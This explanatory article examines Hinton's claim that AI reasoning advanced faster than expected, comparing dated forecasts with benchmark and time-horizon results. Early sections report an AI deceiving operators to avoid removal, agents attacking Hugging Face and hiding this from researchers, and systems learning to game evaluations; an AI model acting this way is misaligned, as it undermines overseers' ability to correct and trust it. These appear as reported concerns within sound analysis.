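# Whether AI Reasoning and Strategic Skill Are Advancing Faster Than Expected, and How the Gains Are Measured

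## Hinton's claim and the terms needed to test it

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by testing what AI systems can do, and they judge their foresight by comparing the results with earlier predictions. Public debate often confuses the two. In a prominent example, Geoffrey Hinton says that AI has improved faster than he expected, particularly at reasoning and at deceiving people. Hinton is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped develop neural networks, the technology behind nearly all current AI. These programs learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Whether his claim is correct depends on what he had expected and on how "reasoning" and "deceiving" are defined when researchers measure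 them.

### What Hinton said

Hinton made the central statement in an interview with Jake Tapper on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), which aired on December 28. Tapper, who had last interviewed Hinton just after Hinton left Google, asked whether progress since then had made him more or less worried. Hinton said he was probably more worried. "It's progressed even faster than I thought," he said, adding that AI had got "better at doing things like reasoning and also at things like deceiving people". Asked about deception, he said that an AI wants to stay in existence to achieve the goals people give it, and that if it believes someone means to get rid of it, "it will make plans to deceive you".

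Hinton used "deceiving" in a fairly narrow sense here, to mean that an AI misleads the people in charge of it to avoid removal. He did not say "manipulating" or "strategic" to Tapper, though he had warned about manipulation in 2023. On May 3 of that year he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "these things will have learned from us", by reading every novel and all of Machiavelli, "how to manipulate people". Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported the remark in an article that Fortune carried. In October 2023 Hinton said on the television program *60 Minutes*, "They will be able to manipulate people" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Both remarks predicted manipulation without giving a date, whereas in 2025 he was reporting deception.

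Testing Hinton's claim requires distinguishing deception, manipulation, persuasion and strategic skill. Deception means making people believe something false. Manipulation is broader and covers any influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. Persuasion is broader still, and means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means, so a model can become more persuasive simply by offering better arguments. Strategic skill is the ability to choose actions well when the result depends on how other agents respond. Planning to deceive an operator takes some strategic skill, because the plan has to allow for what the operator will check. Poker also takes strategic skill, but getting better at poker does not in itself make a model more likely to lie to its operator.

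Hinton had spoken at more length about reasoning in Toronto in June 2025. According to the Canadian Press report *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*, published in Pique Newsmagazine, he said that AI kept getting better at reasoning and had passed the level many experts had expected for 2025. This claim is the reporter's paraphrase, while the direct quotations concern whether AI reasons at all. Hinton said that when a model gets a slightly harder problem, "it takes longer and it still gets it right", but when the problem is too hard, it fails completely and people conclude that it never could reason. He thought this a poor inference, since people also solve simple problems and stumble on complicated ones. Nick Frosst, a former student of his who co-founded the AI company Cohere, spoke at the same event. He expected language models to automate 20 to 30 percent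 of the work people do at a computer and saw a limit beyond that, whereas Hinton was worried about 80 percent.

By the autumn of 2026, Hinton was talking mostly about controlling AI. In September he told reporters that Congress might have one year left to impose safety measures. Days later he gave *The Atlantic* a concrete example of deception, which Ma (2026) summarized in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He said AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools) had worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had conspired to hide their actions from the researchers.

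Hinton gave a more personal example in a podcast interview on October 6, which Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026) recounts in Chinese. He had discussed a half-formed idea about an algorithm, from his work thirty years earlier, with OpenAI's model GPT. The model pointed out a problem, suggested an experiment, and ran it on a small set of data. At his request, it then ran the experiment on a larger set and returned the new result in minutes. One such round with a graduate student used to take about a week. Hinton is well placed to judge the model's reasoning, but this is a single case, and he chose the problem and interpreted the results himself.

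In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Hinton conceded that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is closer than he ever believed, as Field (2026) worded it in *'Sock puppets'*. The same month, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and he answered, "I think there is a significant chance of that."

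### What he had predicted

Hinton says AI has advanced "faster than I thought," but his best-known forecast overestimated its progress. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton does not always underestimate AI, so his surprise carries a little more weight, but the forecast also shows that his expectations can be far off.

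In March 2023, Hinton shortened his estimate of when general AI would arrive. The transcript *CBS interview with Geoffrey Hinton published March 25th, 2023* records that he had until recently thought it would take 20 to 50 years and now thought it "may be 20 years or less". He would not completely rule out five years. University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* reports the same change and describes general AI as a machine with human levels of intelligence. Counting from 2023, the new range ends in 2043, the year the old one began. The revision is large, but the new forecast is too wide for anything in 2026 to refute it.

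The Associated Press reported in May 2023 that Hinton had recently also changed his mind about the reasoning abilities of these systems. If his answer to Tapper refers to the period Tapper asked about, AI advanced faster than he expected even after he had raised his expectations. The size of that gap cannot be measured directly, because in 2023 Hinton gave no numerical forecast for reasoning, such as a score on a named test by a named year, or for deception or manipulation.

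Hinton gave CNN one figure that can be tested. He said the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months. In coding, he said, AI had gone from tasks that take a minute to tasks that take an hour, and in a few years it would manage projects that take months. His arithmetic is sound. A month of full-time work is roughly 160 hours, which is a little over seven doublings from one hour. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long projects in about 51 months, in the spring of 2030. But the figure concerns software tasks, and he gave it at the end of the period that had surprised him, so it can't be used as evidence of what he expected at the beginning.

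Hinton also gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, but this is the probability of a single event, and no test of present ability can confirm it. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports a warning that AI could trigger a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Because the warning says only that this "could" happen, it is consistent with an incident occurring or not. In August 2026, Hinton said "nobody really has a clue" what AI will be like in ten years' time, as Egan (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI*.

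### How language models learn to reason

The systems in question are language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one quarter gives an error of 2 bits, and a probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit. To produce text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

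Hinton's remark about Machiavelli rests on this stage. The training text contains a lot of lying, flattery and scheming, and a model that predicts a swindler's next line well has learned something about how swindlers talk.

Developers then train the model further to make it useful. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and developers adjust the model toward the kind that gets high ratings. Field reports Hinton's objection that a system trained this way can learn to produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

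A language model asked for 47 × 36 can try to produce the answer at once, or it can first write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the sum is 1,692. These intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. They help because every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can build on partial results. In current usage, a reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to work through a problem at length in this way before it answers.

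Most of that training uses verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably, such as a sum with a known answer or software that has to pass a set of tests. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Suppose it makes eight and two are correct. The checker gives 1 to each correct attempt and 0 to the others, for an average of 0.25. The correct attempts score 0.75 above the average, and the training program makes their tokens more probable in proportion to that difference. The six failures score 0.25 below, so their tokens become less probable. The program repeats this process over many thousands of problems. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

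In the simplest version, the checker evaluates only the final answer. Training reinforces habits that lead to correct answers more often, which in practice include double-checking, going back after a mistake, and writing more when the problem is harder. This is the pattern Hinton described in Toronto. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, about a year and a half after Hinton revised his timeline. Part of his surprise may reflect that the training method's capabilities had not yet been publicly demonstrated when he revised it.

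The method also gives a reason to expect uneven progress, because it is harder to apply to tasks like negotiation and business planning, where no program can quickly check whether a choice was wise or a plan is sound. Another weakness is that a checker with a loophole rewards attempts that exploit it. In the podcast interview that Huxiu summarized, Hinton worried that reinforcement learning may teach a capable enough system how to pass an evaluation, and that good behavior in a test might then show only that the system is good at tests.

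An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. People who say that AI has "got better at reasoning" by some amount are nearly always citing a benchmark.

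### Three questions inside one claim

Hinton's sentence combines three questions that need different evidence: how fast ability is rising (speed), whether the rate of improvement has itself increased (acceleration), and whether the result beat a forecast made beforehand (surprise). An invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

Suppose a benchmark consists of increasingly long puzzles, and a model's score is the number of steps in the longest one it can solve. The best model scores 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 1. Based on that gain, an observer forecasts another 10 steps every year.

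| Year | Longest puzzle solved (steps) | Growth on the year before | Straight-line forecast from year 1 | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | |
| 1 | 20 | ×2 | | |
| 2 | 40 | ×2 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | ×2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 160 | ×2 | 50 | 110 |
| 5 | 320 | ×2 | 60 | 260 |

The score in year *t* is 10 × 2^*t*, so it doubles every year and its logarithm rises by the same amount each year. The observer's forecast is wrong by more each time, and the observer could sincerely say every year that progress had been even faster than expected, although the growth rate never changes. A second observer who had forecast annual doubling would not have been surprised.

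Whether the pace has increased depends on whether pace means the amount added each year or the percentage by which the total grows. The yearly gain in this series rises from 10 steps to 160, so the pace increases by the first measure. For a quantity without a ceiling, the percentage is usually more informative, because steady compounding then counts as a steady pace. It works badly for test scores that cannot exceed 100 percent.

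Progress can also accelerate without being faster than expected. This would have happened if growth in the table had gone from doubling to tripling in year 3 and someone had predicted the change in year 1.

Hinton's interview with CNN fits the table closely. He said that progress had been faster than he thought, and a few minutes later he described a doubling every seven months. A constant doubling time is steady exponential growth, so progress surprised him but, by his own figure, did not accelerate. He addresses acceleration in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper he and several other researchers published on September 28, 2026. It considers the possibility that AI that helps build its successors will make each round of development quicker than the last. According to Huxiu, the paper describes the evidence as preliminary and names computing power, data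 and training time as possible bottlenecks.

To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers need to give the same test under the same conditions at different dates. Detecting acceleration takes at least three results, because two give only one growth rate, and it takes many more if the scores are noisy. Judging whether progress was surprising requires a forecast that was recorded before the result was known and was precise enough to be wrong. Hinton gave no such forecast for reasoning or deception, so any test of whether AI has beaten expectations has to use forecasts from people who gave numbers and dates.

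## Comparing dated forecasts with results

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a number or probability, and a resolution rule, which defines in advance what counts as the event happening. Elon Musk gave only a date when he said that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", meaning 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts for that year, rates this mostly false but says that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The review also includes a forecast that is easier to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. No model solved one that year.

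The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Because the outcome was no, McLau's 60 percent scores 0.6², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent every time.

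### A worked example

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. One question concerned the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. As the Forecasting Research Institute recounts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Their Brier scores are:

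- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.914² ≈ 0.84
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.95

Both scores are close to the worst possible. They are also close to each other, although the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely, because squared error barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. Logarithmic error, which developers use to train language models, distinguishes them better. It was about 3.5 bits for the experts and about 5.4 bits for the superforecasters.

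A single bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong to give a low probability. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by answering honestly. A forecaster who assigns 8.6 percent to many events, 8.6 percent of which happen, averages about 0.08 but still scores 0.84 on roughly one question in twelve. Deciding whether AI has beaten expectations therefore takes a longer record of forecasts.

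### The underestimates of 2021 and 2022

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned an early forecasting contest in August 2021. Between 60 and 70 people on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score AI would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two test image and video recognition.

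| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that the forecasters had given a 90 percent chance. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. He later gave a talk about the forecasts and results, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

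The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7 percent to 50.3 percent, in results published the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the prediction of 12.7 percent would have been too high. But luck does not explain the error for the following year, when the 2021 forecast was 21 percent and the result was 69.6 percent.

The forecasters may also have had too little incentive to try hard, since the prize money averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could give. Steinhardt could partly check both concerns against a separate forecast, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit on its ranges. Its members predicted MATH scores for 2026, and the June 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile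 of their forecast.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June and did much better. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU badly again, though they had an extra month of information. So the pace of progress in 2023 surprised some forecasters but not others working from the same public record.

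The first round of the 2022 tournament took place at about the time Minerva was released. The superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast in that round for the 2024 MATH score was 55 percent, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. They raised their forecasts before the final round, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The final probabilities were still low on all four AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights. QuALITY, the one benchmark here that Steinhardt did not use, tests comprehension of long texts.

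| Outcome that occurred | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

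By the time of the Institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. On these, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than the trend rule.

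That result is humbling for forecasters, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it might seem, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A mechanical rule does well on both, but a trend line through the MATH scores of 2021 and early 2022 would have been nearly flat and would not have predicted Minerva's score.

### The survey for 2025

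Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the best scores on five AI benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers of the 421 participants. Of the five, RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored on a scale where 1 is a human expert's result. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs in Python software to fix, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple work on a computer desktop. FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

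| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

Epoch AI judges the median forecast mostly right, except on Cybench. OSWorld is arguably another exception, because a correction after publication raised its result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent. The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath should also count for less. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the organizers later updated the reference scores that participants saw. Some forecasters therefore already knew of more than half of the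 year's rise on FrontierMath when they answered.

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters predicted scores that were too high. They reasoned that fixing software suits reasoning models, that AI companies work hard to raise this score, and that benchmark scores tend to climb quickly toward the maximum once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81 percent. Faulty problems probably don't explain it, since they make up an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the set, and the many models Epoch AI has run have together solved 87 percent of the problems. On Cybench, the forecasts were too low because some forecasters failed to extend the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

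AI Digest recruited the participants mainly through its newsletter and X. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success shows that the 2025 benchmark results were close to what people who already expected very fast progress had predicted. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

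The forecasters were less accurate about AI revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even from a corrected $6.4 billion, threefold growth, the top of the forecasters' usual range, would have produced only $19.2 billion.

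Other forecasts and scenarios for 2025 were higher than the survey's median and turned out too high. On Metaculus, 293 people forecast whether an AI would score over 85 percent on FrontierMath before 2026, and the question resolved as No. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt looked back on arguments that the best models might by then have reached a time horizon of eight hours. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The evaluation organization METR publishes the best-known estimates. GPT-5, then new, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, where a commenter noted that SWE-bench scores were also below those in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

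Greenblatt nevertheless found that progress had sped up in 2025, when time horizons doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Progress was still slower than in a scenario that well-informed people had taken seriously.

### An expert panel's forecasts since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Some of its forecasts are for dates decades away, but the outcomes of several others are already known.

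The clearest miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems. In the first three rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute reported, the experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving one by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts said at least 81 percent and the least confident quarter 30 percent or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the problems. The experts' Brier score is good, at 0.4², or 0.16, but it doesn't take the date into account. Spread evenly over fifteen years, 60 percent comes to 4 points a year, or about 5 percent for the fifteen months from the panel's start to OpenAI's proof. Unless the experts put more of the probability in the early years, the timing should have surprised them about as much as the Olympiad gold surprised the tournament's experts.

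The experts also doubted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Only 23 percent of them predicted it, as did 6 percent of the public. The Institute explains saturation as AI solving, on its own, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days. The 2030 deadline is still four years away. Other forecasters expected most of the rise much sooner. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best score on the original FrontierMath problems would reach about 80 percent by the end of that year, double the best score at the end of 2025.

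Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the 2030 forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 14 percent forecast amounts to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, but none had solved more than one.

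The second forecast was for time horizons at the stricter standard of 80 percent success. When the round opened on April 20, 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months to go. In June, METR (2026) found that the next model, Mythos 5, generally did better on hard software tasks than an early version of that preview. The panel's median was very probably too low again.

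### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

Cotra's forecasts are a good test case because she publishes them with her reasons and later scores them. She came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025, although she overestimated progress on every benchmark in it except FrontierMath. On January 14, 2026, she published new predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by December 31 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might have been faster.

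Cotra abandoned that forecast within weeks. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, half of what she had forecast for the end of the year. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote that she now expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year on the kinds of software tasks METR used, if anyone could measure it.

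Part of Cotra's reasoning was that very long tasks may not be as hard as their length suggests. A month of software work usually divides into pieces that different people can do, whereas a one-hour debugging job is hard to split up because each step depends on the one before. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, and other agents can assign the work and keep the records, then the time one person would need for the whole project is no longer much of an obstacle. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

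METR published its next major measurement on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If that figure is accurate, Cotra's January median was 3 hours too low, and her revised guess was nearly four times too high.

METR had changed its tasks, which complicates the comparison. The update added far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This hardly affects the January forecast, because Cotra was predicting whatever figure METR would report, and she said at the time that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours. Her second forecast was about tasks like the old ones, but the old tasks could not have confirmed it. METR (2026) acknowledged in March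 that none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and in June 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's time horizon.

An earlier revision gives some idea of how much changing the tasks can affect the estimate. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. With the new set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in their distribution of difficulty, so the revised figures would measure a slightly different quantity.

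Individual time horizons are less certain than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of up to that size in the November figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, which includes Cotra's first forecast but not the second.

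A rough calculation suggests that the new tasks did lower the figure. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and a year of growth at that rate would raise this to about 49 hours. The gap between that and METR's figure may exist because the new tasks are harder than the old ones for the same human working time, though ordinary measurement error could also account for it. If the new tasks are harder, a longer version of the old set might have given a result between Cotra's two forecasts. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours remains the better forecast of what METR reported, and nobody has properly tested the guess of 100 hours.

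### Ten forecasts about particular tasks

Cotra's January post also listed ten tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. She thought there was about an 80 percent chance that AI could do each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20 percent chance for each harder one. In August she scored the tasks in a third post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on August 13 | Harder task (20%) | Status on August 13 |
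|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding original game | Not done |
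| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

AI was furthest ahead in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, and in the preceding months AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. Cotra marked the harder mathematics task as ambiguous because some readers doubted that AI could explain such results well enough to write the paper unaided. AI was still far from completing the wedding task. She reasoned that companies have a strong incentive to offer such a service, and that she would have heard about the first one.

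Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She based this more on how early AI completed some tasks, and how close it seemed to completing others, than on the number of successes, which roughly matched her forecast. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, four easy and one hard. About 60 percent of the forecast period had passed by August 13, so she should have seen three by then if successes arrived evenly. She counted three, or four with the mathematics paper. She scored the tasks with help from two AI models, whose scores differed on the birthday party and, at first, on the video. Cotra adds that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

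### Whose expectations AI has beaten

The underestimates are numerous but not independent. If the tournament's four AI outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models, and two also depended on competition mathematics, so a forecaster who misjudged language models once in 2022 would have been wrong about all four. If a single cause had decided every outcome, the chance of all four could have been as high as the probability given to the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

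The choice of questions also affects these comparisons. Organizers tend to pick benchmarks on which models still do badly but seem likely to improve, because few people want forecasts of a score that is stuck at 5 or 98 percent. The forecasts are usually for the best score so far, which can rise a long way in a year but cannot fall. If that score starts at 7 percent, a forecast can be too low by 90 points, but it can be too high only by the amount of growth it predicted. Under these conditions, some large underestimates would occur even if forecasters had no general tendency to underestimate AI.

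Still, the errors of 2021 and 2022 were much larger than those of 2025. The length of the forecasts doesn't explain the difference, since Steinhardt's first forecasts and the AI Digest survey both looked about a year ahead. Later forecasters had more years of scores to extrapolate from and had seen their predecessors fail, but they were also different people, which may matter more. In the last weeks of 2025, when the AI Digest forecasts were turning out roughly right, the expert panel was predicting programming scores that GPT-5.2 soon more than doubled. Profession does not seem to explain this gap, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The AI Digest group was largely self-selected from people who follow AI closely and expect a great deal of it.

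The general public probably had more reason to be surprised, because its median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71 percent of the panel's comparisons. The heads of AI companies expected more progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a far bolder forecast than the panel's. Compared with that forecast, everything that happened in 2026 could seem roughly on schedule.

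Specialists still report surprise without having made a numerical forecast beforehand. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) then wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realized. Like Hinton's remark to Tapper, this is good evidence of what one informed person expected, but nobody can score it as a forecast.

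Whether progress beat the forecasts also depends on the subject. Forecasters underestimated progress most in mathematics, from MATH in 2022 to the Olympiad and the Millennium problem, and Cotra also found AI furthest ahead there in 2026. They may have overestimated progress on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with internal figures from two AI companies. At 80 percent success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own estimate for its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. These contests provide no results on deception and manipulation, because AI Digest's only question in the area, about persuasion, closed without an answer when OpenAI dropped that category from its risk framework.

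## Reading a reasoning benchmark score

The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 came within a percentage point of the best score, 40.7 percent. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark's new version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, reports that the organization addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026. Some correct answers were presumably marked wrong in 2025. A score depends on the questions, the grading and the test conditions as well as the model, so comparing two scores requires knowing how much these differed.

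### Who writes the questions and who checks the answers

More than 70 mathematicians worked with Epoch AI on FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The corrected version has 338 problems, twelve of them public. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains 43 at research level. A Tier 4 contributor recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that models solved 2 percent of FrontierMath when it appeared in late 2024 and were expected to stay below 5 percent for years. Within months they reached 10 to 25 percent. Epoch AI then commissioned harder problems, of the kind a mathematician might work on personally or give to an advanced postdoc.

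Contributors could make a question as abstract as they liked, provided the answer was a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. This rules out lucky guesses and lets a computer grade the answers. The model may reason and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A match earns 1 point and anything else earns 0.

However, no grader reads the model's argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) questions how well such tests measure reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through memory or a shortcut.

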